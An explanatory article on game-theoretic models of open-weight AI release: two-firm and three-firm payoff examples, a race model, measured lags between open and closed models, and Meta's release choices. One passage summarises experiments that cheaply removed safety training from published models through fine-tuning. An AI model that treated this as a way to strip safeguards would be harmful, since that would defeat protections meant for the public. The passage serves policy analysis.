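# Game-theoretic models of open-weight AI release under competition and safety review

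## Publishing model weights as a move in a game

Game-theoretic models of open-weight AI release describe how developers of large AI models choose between publishing a trained model for anyone to download and keeping it to sell access. Economists and computer scientists treat the choice as a move in a game because its result depends on what rival developers do. A published model can take customers from a competitor, but the competitor can also learn from it. If the model is dangerous, it may harm people who had no part in the decision to publish it. Some developers and governments therefore want a safety evaluation before publication, and such a requirement also changes what the firms do.

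A model's weights are a very long list of numbers. A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through a series of arithmetic operations. The weights are the values in those operations that the model learns in training, and they determine how much each part of the input counts. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour. Producing the weights requires an expensive training run, but copying them afterwards costs almost nothing.

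An open-weight release publishes a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Amazon released one such model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. According to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*, its licence lets users run, fine-tune (train further on their own data), modify and redistribute the model, including commercially, subject to an acceptable use policy. Amazon also sells access to Ergo on its own cloud, so a firm can publish its weights and still earn revenue from them.

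Open-weight is a narrower term than open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models* points out that openness is a matter of degree, since a developer may publish the code that runs a model but withhold the weights, or publish the weights under a restrictive licence.

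In a closed release, the developer offers the model only through its own service, which it can monitor, change or withdraw. Control over safeguards is a large part of the difference between closed and open releases. According to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), when the French company Mistral published the weights of its Large 4 model in the autumn of 2026, it warned that the protections on its own service do not automatically carry over to copies that others host.

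A staged release widens access in steps, for example to vetted users first, then to the public through a service, then to everyone through the weights. A leak can bypass these steps. Early in 2023, Meta gave its first LLaMA model only to people who applied for it, but the weights leaked on 3 March. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Meta at first tried to have the copies taken down, then on 18 July published the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

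### What a model of the choice has to capture

Unlike most business decisions, publishing model weights cannot be reversed, because a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hedlin (2026) writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that there is no "kill switch", even though he argues for more open-weight releases by American firms. Anthropic, which keeps its own leading models closed, gives the same reason in *Our position on open-weights models* (July 2026) for thinking that open weights may carry a higher risk.

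Built-in safeguards do not make up for the inability to recall published weights either, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards away. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) reviews experiments in which one team undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing and another removed safeguards with roughly a hundred training examples. These were older models, and Anthropic mentions newer training methods that may do better. The review also cites researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, but a developer can shut down such a service. The key point for the theory is that a firm that withholds its weights today can publish them next month, while a firm that has published them cannot withdraw them if a hazard then comes to light.

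Rivals can also use a firm's published weights, and the benefit they draw is called a spillover. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, Hugging Face, the main repository for open models, found that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released between January and July 2026 were adapted from Chinese ones, through fine-tuning, compression, conversion or other changes. This is good evidence that spillovers exist but weaker evidence that they help direct competitors, because the two companies that put up the most new repositories were the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, and much of what they uploaded served to make models run well on their own hardware. The publisher may benefit too, since outsiders fix faults and build extensions, and a good reputation helps with recruitment. These returns to the publisher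 are called the community gain.

Part of the harm from releasing model weights falls on people outside the industry. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes a model's risks as spreading internationally and irreversibly once its weights are out. According to IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of February 2026 found that misuse is harder to prevent and trace with open-weight models. Economists call this kind of harm an externality. The firm that causes it does not bear it, and so has no commercial reason to weigh it.

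Companies disagree about how much releasing model weights harms safety, and even about whether it does so on balance. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies signed an open letter in July 2026 urging Washington not to restrict open weights. The letter argued, among other things, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Anthropic answered that the opposite is at least as likely. Its main worry is biology, because a vaccine takes far longer to deploy than a pathogen might take to make. Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. No evidence yet settles it, and Özcan and colleagues caution that the absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence about more capable models.

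One company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. One firm's restraint therefore protects the public only as far as other firms share it, so the choice to publish weights calls for game theory and not just a cost-benefit analysis of one firm at a time.

### The two-firm example

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. In this example, the players are two equally strong AI developers, A and B. Each has a finished model and must either hold its weights, selling the model as a closed service, or publish them. Each decides without knowing the other's choice. The payoff is a number that represents everything the firm itself cares about, chiefly profit and market position. The numbers here are illustrative and not based on data.

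| Illustrative payoffs | B holds | B publishes |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 5 |
| A publishes | A gets 5, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B holds, A gets 4 from holding and 5 from publishing. If B publishes, A gets 1 from holding and 2 from publishing. A gains 1 by publishing in either case, so publishing is a dominant action, meaning one that is the best response to everything the rival might do. A therefore does not need to guess what B is planning. The game is symmetric, so B publishes too.

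Both firms end up with 2. Had both held, each would have had 4.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of actions in which no player gains by changing its own action alone. One can find the equilibria of a small game by checking each cell of the table. If both firms hold, either can raise its payoff from 4 to 5 by publishing, so that cell is not an equilibrium. If only one publishes, the other can raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by publishing too, so those cells are not equilibria either. If both publish, a firm that went back to holding would drop from 2 to 1. Publication by both is therefore the only equilibrium, although both firms would be better off if both held. This pattern is called the prisoner's dilemma. A mutual promise to hold would not by itself solve the problem, because each firm would still gain 1 by breaking it.

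In the table, each firm starts with a payoff of 4, gains 1 if it publishes, and loses 3 if its rival publishes. The joint payoff is therefore 8 if neither firm publishes, 6 if one does, and 4 if both do. Both the gain and the loss are net figures. The gain of 1 is the community gain plus the value of the customers won, minus what the firm loses by no longer having the model to itself. The loss of 3 is the value of the customers a firm loses to its rival's model, which anyone can run, minus what it recovers through the spillover.

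A release plausibly hurts closed competitors. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a study of one online marketplace in which the shares of open and closed models moved with their relative prices and capabilities, as one would expect if the two compete. The study does not establish that competitors lose three times what the publisher gains, but the example requires only that they lose more than the publisher gains.

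### Adding the hazard

So far the table includes only what the firms care about. Now suppose each model independently has a 0.25 probability of being hazardous, meaning that publishing it would let someone do serious harm. If both firms hold, no hazardous model is public. If only one publishes, the probability that a hazardous model is public is 0.25. If both publish, the probability that both models are safe is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, so the probability that at least one hazardous model is public is 1 - 0.5625 = 0.4375.

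That figure results from the firms' dominant actions but appears nowhere in their payoffs. If a firm had to bear a loss whenever its own published model turned out to be hazardous, its expected loss from publishing would be a quarter of that amount. Publishing brings in 1, so the firm would hold if the loss exceeded 4, in the example's illustrative units, and would still publish if it were smaller.

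Independence is a strong assumption. If B had built its model on A's, or both had started from the same published base, the two models would tend to be hazardous together, and the chance of at least one public hazard would lie between 0.25 and 0.4375. Even with independence, the second release adds less to that chance than the first (0.1875 against 0.25). This is a simple case of marginal harm, the harm a release adds to what public models already make possible.

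### Other payoffs, other games

The dilemma depends on its illustrative payoffs, and other illustrative payoffs that are just as easy to defend give other games. If a lone publisher gets 3 instead of 5, perhaps because it loses more in revenue by giving the model away than it gains in reputation, a firm does best to hold when its rival holds (4 against 3) and to publish when its rival publishes (2 against 1). The game then has two equilibria, one in which both hold and one in which both publish, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If a lone publisher still gets 5 but joint publication gives each firm 6, because each gains a great deal from the other's weights, publishing is dominant again, but both firms do better than if both held. If joint publication gives each firm only 0.5, one firm publishes and the other holds.

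A published model of the choice shows how much rides on what the firms are assumed to want. Earlier models of an AI race mostly let the players choose between safe and unsafe development. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, put the choice between open and closed at the centre instead. In their model a firm's position in the race is the sum of its own progress, its community gain if it publishes, and the spillovers that it receives from every rival that publishes. Its payoff is its own position minus that of its best competitor. With only two firms, publishing changes A's payoff by

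A's community gain - B's spillover from A's weights.

Whatever B does, A publishes if this difference is positive and holds if it is negative, so each firm again has a dominant action unless the two terms are equal. But this can't lead to a prisoner's dilemma, because each firm's payoff is its lead over the other, and both leads can't shrink at once. If two equal firms both publish, they stay level and make more progress than if both had held. The two-firm example produces a dilemma because its firms care about earnings, and competition between two freely available models can reduce the earnings of both. Which description better fits a given laboratory is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a company that depends on subscriptions and one that mainly wants to be first.

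The example also leaves out the people who use the models, so it doesn't show whether the world as a whole ends up worse off when both firms do. Even Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, since users pay only for the computing needed to run them. Part of what A and B lose by publishing presumably reaches customers as lower prices. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) includes such a customer in its game, a company that builds an application on a developer's model and can adapt it more cheaply the more open the model is. A full welfare account would weigh these gains against the 0.4375.

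That paper also has two periods, in which an established developer first sets its price and openness and a new entrant then competes for the customer. The two-firm example has one round, so it cannot show a firm holding now in order to publish later, or holding because it fears how its rival will behave with the next generation of models. For the same reason, the table does not reflect the irreversibility of publication. The example also makes publication all or nothing, whereas *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) lets a developer choose how open to be. Finally, the example treats A and B as equals, unlike real developers. The UK's AI Security Institute, whose estimate Hedlin cites, put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities.

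In late 2026 the companies that publish the weights of their leading models include Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu in China, Mistral in France, and Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and now Amazon in the United States. Meta publishes some of its models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed, although OpenAI signed the July letter defending the right to publish. Amazon (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 as closed in the comparison table that accompanied Ergo. In a ranking of 1 September 2026 by the testing company Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Mozilla, the top four models were closed and the next four open. Under the payoff table, two equal firms would both have published.

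## Why a firm that trails its rivals publishes its weights

Real developers differ in how much progress they make without outside help. The race model of Mladenovic and colleagues, in which a firm's payoff is its lead over its best-placed rival, can represent this by giving each firm its own baseline for that progress. Community gain (g here, δ in the paper) and spillovers then add to the baseline as before.

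Only the leading firm can have a positive payoff. The model takes this winner-takes-all form because it represents a race for scientific leadership, which would be measured by public benchmarks, not sales.

### The rule for publishing

To decide, a firm compares its payoff if it publishes with its payoff if it holds. Its baseline is the same in both cases. So are the spillovers it receives, since those depend only on what its rivals do. These terms cancel, which leaves

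gain from publishing = g - (best rival's position if the firm publishes - best rival's position if it holds).

A firm therefore publishes if g is at least as large as the rise that its release causes in the best rival's position. The best rival may be a different firm with the release than without it, because a release can lift one competitor past another. Lemma 1 in the paper states that a set of choices is a Nash equilibrium when every firm's choice agrees with the publication rule. The printed proof has a sign error, but the lemma is correct.

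The firm's own baseline does not appear in the rule, so being behind matters only indirectly, by affecting who the best rival is and how much that rival can learn from the release.

### Three unequal firms

Suppose three firms have baselines of 10, 8 and 5, and each has a community gain of 1.5. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Illustrative values | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
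| Baseline | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Community gain if it publishes | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| What its release gives firm 1 | – | 1 | 0.3 |
| What its release gives firm 2 | 2.5 | – | 0.8 |
| What its release gives firm 3 | 2.5 | 2 | – |

A firm publishes its weights if doing so raises its best rival by less than 1.5. Firm 1, the leader, withholds its weights because publishing would raise both rivals, and therefore the best of them, by 2.5 whatever else happens. Firm 2 publishes because its best rival is always firm 1, which gains only 1 from the release. Firm 3 also publishes, since its release gives firm 1 only 0.3 and could not raise any rival by more than 0.8. Each firm's choice is best whatever the others do, so this is the only equilibrium.

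| Illustrative positions | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody publishes | 10 | 8 | 5 | 23 |
| Firms 2 and 3 publish (equilibrium) | 11.3 | 10.3 | 8.5 | 30.1 |
| All publish | 12.8 | 12.8 | 11 | 36.6 |

Firm 1 ends up with a better model than if all three firms had withheld their weights, because it learns from the weights the other two publish. But its lead shrinks from 2 to 1, and if it published too, firm 2 would catch up with it.

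The result depends on the assumption that leaders learn little from followers, which Mladenovic and colleagues call reasonable but do not derive. A smaller laboratory that finds a much cheaper way to train would be one exception. If firm 2's release gave firm 1 a gain of 2 instead of 1, firm 2 would withhold its weights, even though it would be just as far behind.

The case for publishing also depends on the form of the payoff. When firm 2 publishes, its lead over firm 3 falls from 2.3 to 1.8, but this doesn't reduce firm 2's payoff in the model, which depends only on how it compares with firm 1. A company that sells to customers would probably mind a competitor catching up from below, so its case for publishing is weaker than in the race model.

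The paper also offers a shortcut, Corollary 1, which doesn't require identifying the best rival. As printed, it says a firm should publish if g exceeds every spillover it receives and hold if g is smaller than all of them. But the spillovers a firm receives have already cancelled out of its decision, so the indices look reversed, and g should be compared with the spillovers the firm gives. For example, suppose A's release brings A a gain of 1 and B a gain of 2, while B's release brings B a gain of 1 and A a gain of 0.5. Under the printed condition, it is an equilibrium for A to publish and B to hold, yet A would raise its payoff by 1 if it held. With the indices swapped, the shortcut gives the right answer for firms 1 and 3 in the larger example. It does not settle firm 2's case, because g = 1.5 lies between the two spillovers firm 2 gives, but Lemma 1 settles all three.

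### Partial openness

So far each firm has published everything or nothing. Mladenovic and colleagues also let a firm choose any degree of openness between 0 and 1, and they count open weights as a partial step, short of full open source. The community gain and the spillovers then grow in proportion to the degree chosen. In the three-firm example, firm 1 loses more than it gains from each increase in its own openness, so it still chooses 0. The other two gain more than they lose, so they still choose 1.

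An intermediate degree of openness can be best when a release would change which rival is best. Suppose firm 1's full release would give firm 2 a gain of 1 and firm 3 a gain of 4, perhaps because firm 3 has more left to learn. If the other two publish, firm 1's payoff is 1 if it stays closed, 1.3 if it opens to a degree of 0.6, and 0.3 if it opens fully. Up to 0.6, firm 2 is the best rival and gains less than firm 1. Beyond 0.6, firm 3 overtakes firm 2, and each further step helps firm 3 more than firm 1.

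An equilibrium always exists when firms can choose partial openness. A firm's payoff, plotted against its own openness, consists of straight segments whose slope can only fall from left to right, so its best choices form a single point or an unbroken interval. Under these conditions, Irving Glicksberg's 1952 fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one combination of choices in which every firm is giving its best response to the others. The theorem does not cover the all-or-nothing game, in which a firm either publishes its weights or withholds them. Nash's general result guarantees an equilibrium in that game, but firms may have to decide at random whether to publish, which is hard to interpret when publication is a single, irreversible act.

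The assumption that gains and spillovers rise in proportion is a simplification, and perhaps a poor one for open weights. Anyone who downloads the weights can run and adapt the model, but learns much less about the data and methods behind it. A firm that publishes only the weights may get most of the community gain while giving its strongest competitors fairly little. If so, open weights are more attractive to a firm than the proportional assumption implies.

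### How hard the equilibrium is to find

For the all-or-nothing game, the paper proves that it is NP-hard to determine whether at least one firm publishes in some equilibrium. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a method that stays fast as the problem grows. The proof turns 3-SAT, a standard problem about whether a logical formula can be true, into a race with one player for each variable in the formula, one for each clause, and one more.

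The result matters little for an actual industry with a handful of leading laboratories, because a computer can check every combination of choices against Lemma 1 almost instantly. Three firms have eight combinations, and ten firms have 1,024. For larger cases, the paper restates the search as a mixed-integer program, a type of problem for which standard software exists.

The races in the proof are also unusual because some players lose ground when another player publishes, as if a rival's release made their own model worse. The proof therefore does not show whether the problem is still hard when releases can only help those who receive them. It also does not cover the problem of finding any single equilibrium, which could be the one in which everybody holds. The paper leaves that question to later work.

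### Whether the equilibrium is good for progress

The paper defines social welfare as total scientific progress, the sum of all positions. According to Corollary 3, an equilibrium maximises this total if and only if every firm publishes exactly when g is at least the rise in its best rival's position. Firms already follow that rule in any equilibrium, apart from ties, so the corollary would make every equilibrium of this kind the best possible outcome for progress.

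The three-firm example contradicts it. All three firms follow the rule and total progress is 30.1, but it would be 36.6 if all three published. A release by firm 1 would add 1.5 to its own position and 2.5 to each rival's, or 6.5 in all, but firm 1 withholds its weights because it counts a rival's gain as a loss. As long as releases only help, total progress is highest when every firm publishes, and an equilibrium reaches that maximum only if every firm publishes.

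The paper justifies its measure by citing the common practice of adding up players' utilities. But the corollary still fails if we add up the payoffs instead of the positions, because the three payoffs sum to -2.8 at equilibrium and to -1.8 if all publish.

The gap between private and total gain suggests a role for subsidies. According to the paper, the EU's AI Act lowers costs for some open-source developers by exempting them from certain duties, but such exemptions do not depend on where a developer stands in the race. In the example, a benefit worth less than 1 to each publisher would not change anyone's behaviour. Firms 2 and 3 would collect it for publishing, which they do anyway, and firm 1 would still withhold its weights.

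Total progress is also a narrow measure of welfare because it leaves out harm. If each of the three models independently had the illustrative 0.25 probability of being hazardous, the chance that at least one hazardous model is public would be about 0.44 at equilibrium and about 0.58 if all three were published.

### The measured lag

If leading firms withhold their weights and trailing firms publish theirs, the best open-weight model should trail the best closed one, and it does. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day of the period, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model and found the latest date when the leading model had not been significantly better. The average gap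 in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open model to have the higher score outright.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. On 70 short tasks, the model did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI puts less weight on the second comparison because it has fewer such simulations.

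It is unclear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. Open models have caught up somewhat by AISI's tests, which had shown a lag of six to ten months on hacking skills through most of 2025. They have slipped slightly by Epoch's overall index, which had shown an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. In October 2026 Epoch reported a lag of six to seven months on hacking skills for the newer GLM-5.3, in a study listed on its *Open-weight models* page.

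The gap between open and closed models may well be larger than the headline figures. Epoch's researchers note that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder to the public ones, and that closed laboratories sometimes don't release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade them and so exaggerate the gap.

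This evidence fits the race model, but it only weakly supports the model's claim that trailing leads firms to publish, because the same lag would appear if publishing caused firms to fall behind. Hedlin reports that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors doubt the economics of a product whose weights are free. A laboratory with less capital can buy less computing power and will probably train a weaker model. To distinguish the two explanations, we would need to observe what firms do when their position changes for an outside reason.

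The evidence from individual models is also mixed. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus of March 2026 scored 149 in Epoch's data, behind the 158 of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, yet Alibaba offered it only through a service. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 141, two days before it launched GPT-5, which scored 150, as a closed model. Both cases are awkward for a theory in which each firm has one model and one choice. Applying the rule to each model separately can easily explain the OpenAI case, because a leading firm can publish a weaker model from which its closest rivals learn little. Alibaba's choice is harder to explain this way, unless its managers thought that the leaders had something to learn from the model or that a paid service was worth more than the community gain.

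### Why Chinese laboratories publish

Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China. One of the possible explanations, based on the race model, is that Chinese laboratories trail the American leaders and gain more from outside help than they lose by helping firms already ahead of them.

One explanation is state policy. The Wire China says the emphasis on open weights has suited both China's AI industry and Beijing, but that limits may now be necessary. On 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping urged the audience at the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. His speech came too late to explain the practice, since Alibaba published Qwen models in 2023 and DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024, but official approval may still make it harder for a laboratory to stop. Beijing's policy also doesn't explain why Mistral in France or Thinking Machines Lab in the United States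 publish their weights.

A shortage of computing power is another reason to publish weights. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, which came out almost six months later and scored nearly as well. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. A laboratory that cannot afford enough chips to serve many customers gives up less revenue when others host its model. The race model captures part of this through a low baseline, but it has no term for revenue, so it leaves out that effect.

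Publishing also helps a laboratory win customers it otherwise could not. Hedlin notes that businesses like to run models on their own systems, where they control their data. This presumably matters most when the alternative is sending it to a company in another country. Low prices help as well. AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

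These explanations lead to different forecasts for a Chinese laboratory that catches up. A laboratory that publishes because it trails should begin to hold back its best models, while one that publishes because of official encouragement or to reach foreign customers should carry on. Moonshot's Kimi K3 of July 2026 is a partial test. According to The Wire China, within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known leaderboard for web-interface programming, and Moonshot still chose to make it an open-weight model. But The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that joint tests by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, put K3 well behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. The race model gives each firm a single position, so it does not clearly predict what a firm will do when it is ahead in one skill and behind in another.

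The Decoder's headline also raises the possibility that Moonshot used distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Distillation lets rivals learn from a closed model, whereas in the race model only publication produces spillovers. Distillation could therefore give a leader more reason to publish. In the three-firm example, suppose each rival could obtain 1 of firm 1's 2.5 by distillation even if firm 1 withheld its weights. Publishing would then raise the best rival by only a further 1.5, which equals the community gain, so firm 1 would be indifferent. If rivals could obtain more than 1 by distillation, firm 1 would publish. Real leaders have so far tried to stop distillation instead. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

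### Meta's changes of policy

Meta has changed course twice, so it is the closest example of what one firm does as its position changes. It published its Llama models from 2023 onwards. On 8 April 2026 it launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, as a closed product. According to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026), the Llama models had a middling reception among users and in independent rankings. Spark was much closer to the front. Epoch gives it 155 points and GPT-5.4 156, well within the margin of error. The open-weight Kimi K2.6, released twelve days after Spark, scored 152.

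So far the history fits the rule. Meta published its weights when it was far behind, and stopped when it had nearly caught up and its rivals had more to learn from it. The Next Web (2026) gave a similar explanation at the time, describing the closure as an attempt to protect technical advances while competitors tried to close a gap. Meta itself presented the closure as temporary, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised new open models.

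He kept the promise within months. On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from its larger Muse model and small enough to run on a laptop. Glimmer is another case of a firm publishing a model well below its best. The launch also illustrates the community gain. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes how the model repository's staff worked with Meta so that several widely used free programs could run the model from the first day.

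The next release is harder to fit to the race model. Meta first offered Muse Spark 1.2 with closed weights, then published them on 15 October 2026 as Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) claims it is the best American open-weight model. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) notes that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its own services. One possible explanation is that Spark 1.2 had aged, and a two-month-old model gives leading rivals little. The race model cannot supply this explanation because it has a single round in which nothing ages.

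Meta's stated reasons are different. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* reports that Zuckerberg has argued against concentrating advanced AI in a few companies. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the long essay he published with Glimmer criticised American restrictions that in his view benefit foreign laboratories. Such arguments suit a company that wants developers to build on its models rather than Chinese ones. The race model leaves out this motive, which overlaps with earning licence fees and locking in customers.

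The model also omits a benefit of staying closed, which is that a firm can collect training data from its users. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* describes a tier of Spark 1.2 that costs less than a tenth of the standard price and on which Meta may train future models with customers' prompts and the answers they receive. A firm gets no such data from people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines. For a firm with many users, g should therefore be reduced by the value of the training data lost by publishing, and it may be small or even negative.

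No one outside Meta can observe g or the spillovers, and with suitable values for them the rule can explain any choice the company makes after the fact. Outsiders can, however, see which models were already public. Arab 48 reports that in Meta's own tests, Spark Open scored 76.4 on a programming benchmark where Kimi K3 scored 85, although it beat K3 on a test of choosing and using software tools. A rival looking for an open model to learn from therefore already had a stronger one for programming, and Meta's release probably helped it less than the same release would have before K3. Mladenovic and colleagues rule out this overlap by assuming that gains are independent, meaning that each release adds the same amount whatever others have published.

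## How openness, price and customer lock-in are chosen together

The November 2026 version of *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, by Fasheng Xu, Xiaoyu Wang, Wei Chen and Karen Xie, centers on prices, customers and a second round of play, none of which are in the race model.

### The players and their payoffs

The developer already in the market is the incumbent, and the competitor that arrives later is the entrant. Their customer, which the paper calls the deployer, is a company that adapts a model for its own application, such as a coding assistant, and earns money when people use it. The game runs as follows:

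1. The incumbent sets a licence fee and a degree of openness.
2. The deployer decides how much effort to put into adapting the incumbent's model, and the public uses the application.
3. In the second period, the entrant offers its own model. Both developers announce their terms, and the deployer picks one of the two models and adapts it.

The licence fee, w, is the price per unit of use of running the model on the developer's own service, and can be high or low. Openness, η, covers everything that makes a model easier to adapt, including downloadable weights, documentation, tools and permissive licence terms.

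The deployer earns θ for each unit of use and pays w. Use equals the quality of the application, which in turn equals the deployer's effort, Q. The cost of effort grows with its square and falls with openness, so in the first period

deployer's profit = (θ - w)Q - cQ²/(1 + η),

where c sets the general level of adaptation costs. This profit is highest when Q = (1 + η)(θ - w)/2c. The deployer therefore does more with a model that is cheaper or more open. The incumbent earns wQ, and earns a fee again in the second period only if the deployer stays. Otherwise the entrant earns it.

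In the second period, the deployer's adaptation cost can fall whether it stays with the incumbent or switches to the rival. If it stays, the cost is divided by 1 + kQ₁, where Q₁ is its effort in the first period and k measures how much its experience with the incumbent's model helps. If it switches, the cost is divided by 1 + η₁, because it can reuse the tools and technical information that the incumbent published in the first period. This spillover makes the rival's model cheaper for the deployer to adopt, whereas the spillover in the race model improves the rival's model itself.

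### Solving the game backwards

Nothing follows the second period, so neither developer has a later competitor to fear and both open their models fully. The entrant charges the low fee by assumption. Xu and colleagues also limit k to a range in which the incumbent must match that fee to keep its customer. Both developers then offer the same terms, and the deployer stays if

kQ₁ ≥ η₁,

meaning that its experience with the incumbent's model is worth at least as much as what it can reuse with the entrant's.

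Greater openness brings the incumbent more use and revenue in the first period, but too much openness loses it the deployer in the second. The incumbent therefore has only three strategies to compare. Under Harvest, it opens its model fully and charges the high fee, accepting that the deployer will leave in the second period. Under Defend, it also charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges the low fee, which lets it keep the deployer with a more open model than under Defend.

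The table applies the paper's formulas to the parameter values in its main illustration (θ = 5, c = 1, fees of 2.5 and 0.5, and a maximum openness of 1.5). The values are illustrative, not estimates.

| Illustrative values | k = 0.10 | k = 0.21 | k = 0.26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's profit from Harvest | 7.8 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Incumbent's profit from Defend | 6.8 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Incumbent's profit from Dominate | 5.1 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
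| Best strategy | Harvest | Defend | Dominate |
| First-period fee | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| First-period openness | 1.5 | 0.36 | 1.41 |

When k is 0.10, experience ties the deployer only weakly to the incumbent's model. To keep the deployer at the high fee, the incumbent would have to cut openness to 0.14, which would lose more current revenue than the deployer's future business is worth. The incumbent therefore harvests current revenue and lets the deployer leave. Above a k of 0.192, keeping the deployer becomes worthwhile, and openness drops abruptly from 1.5 to 0.32. It then rises gradually to 0.42, because stronger learning lets the incumbent publish a little more without losing the deployer.

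When k rises above 0.237, the incumbent switches to the low fee. The deployer then adapts the model more heavily, and so gains enough experience to stay even though the incumbent publishes much more. Openness jumps to 1.14 and approaches its maximum as k nears 0.267, the top of the permitted range. With other parameter values, one or more of the three strategies may never be best, so openness need not fall and then rise.

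Under Defend, a developer restricts openness at first and opens fully later. Meta did something similar with Muse Spark 1.2. The resemblance is only suggestive, since developers in the model open up in the second period because the game is about to end. The assumption that the game ends then also makes irreversibility harmless. The incumbent cannot become less open in the second period, but no developer in the model would want to.

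The model also fits open weights imperfectly. Once the weights are public, customers can bypass the publisher's service, so the publisher would struggle to charge the high fee that Harvest requires. Xu and colleagues consider only customers who buy the developer's own hosted service. Their main example is Alibaba, which publishes the weights of Qwen3-32B and charges companies to run it on Alibaba's cloud. Harvest is more plausible for a developer that publishes tools and documentation but keeps the weights private.

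In the two-firm example, a firm loses 3 when its rival publishes, mostly because customers leave. If lock-in from experience with the firm's own model kept most of them, the loss might be only 0.5. Each firm would then get 4 + 1 - 0.5 = 4.5 if both published, more than the 4 each gets if both hold, so publishing would no longer be a dilemma. These payoffs are illustrative, and they assume that a firm still gains 1 by publishing. Lock-in would probably reduce that gain too, since part of it comes from winning the rival's customers.

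### When compulsory openness lowers welfare

Suppose a regulator requires the incumbent to be fully open in the first period. For every permitted value of k, a fully open incumbent loses the deployer even if it charges the low fee. It therefore has no reason to charge the low fee, so it harvests.

The effect on welfare depends on what the incumbent would otherwise have done. Xu and colleagues define welfare as the profits of both developers and the deployer, plus the benefit to users. An incumbent that would have harvested anyway is unaffected. One that would have defended becomes more open and charges the same fee, so welfare rises. One that would have chosen Dominate becomes more open but also raises its fee, which have opposite effects on the deployer.

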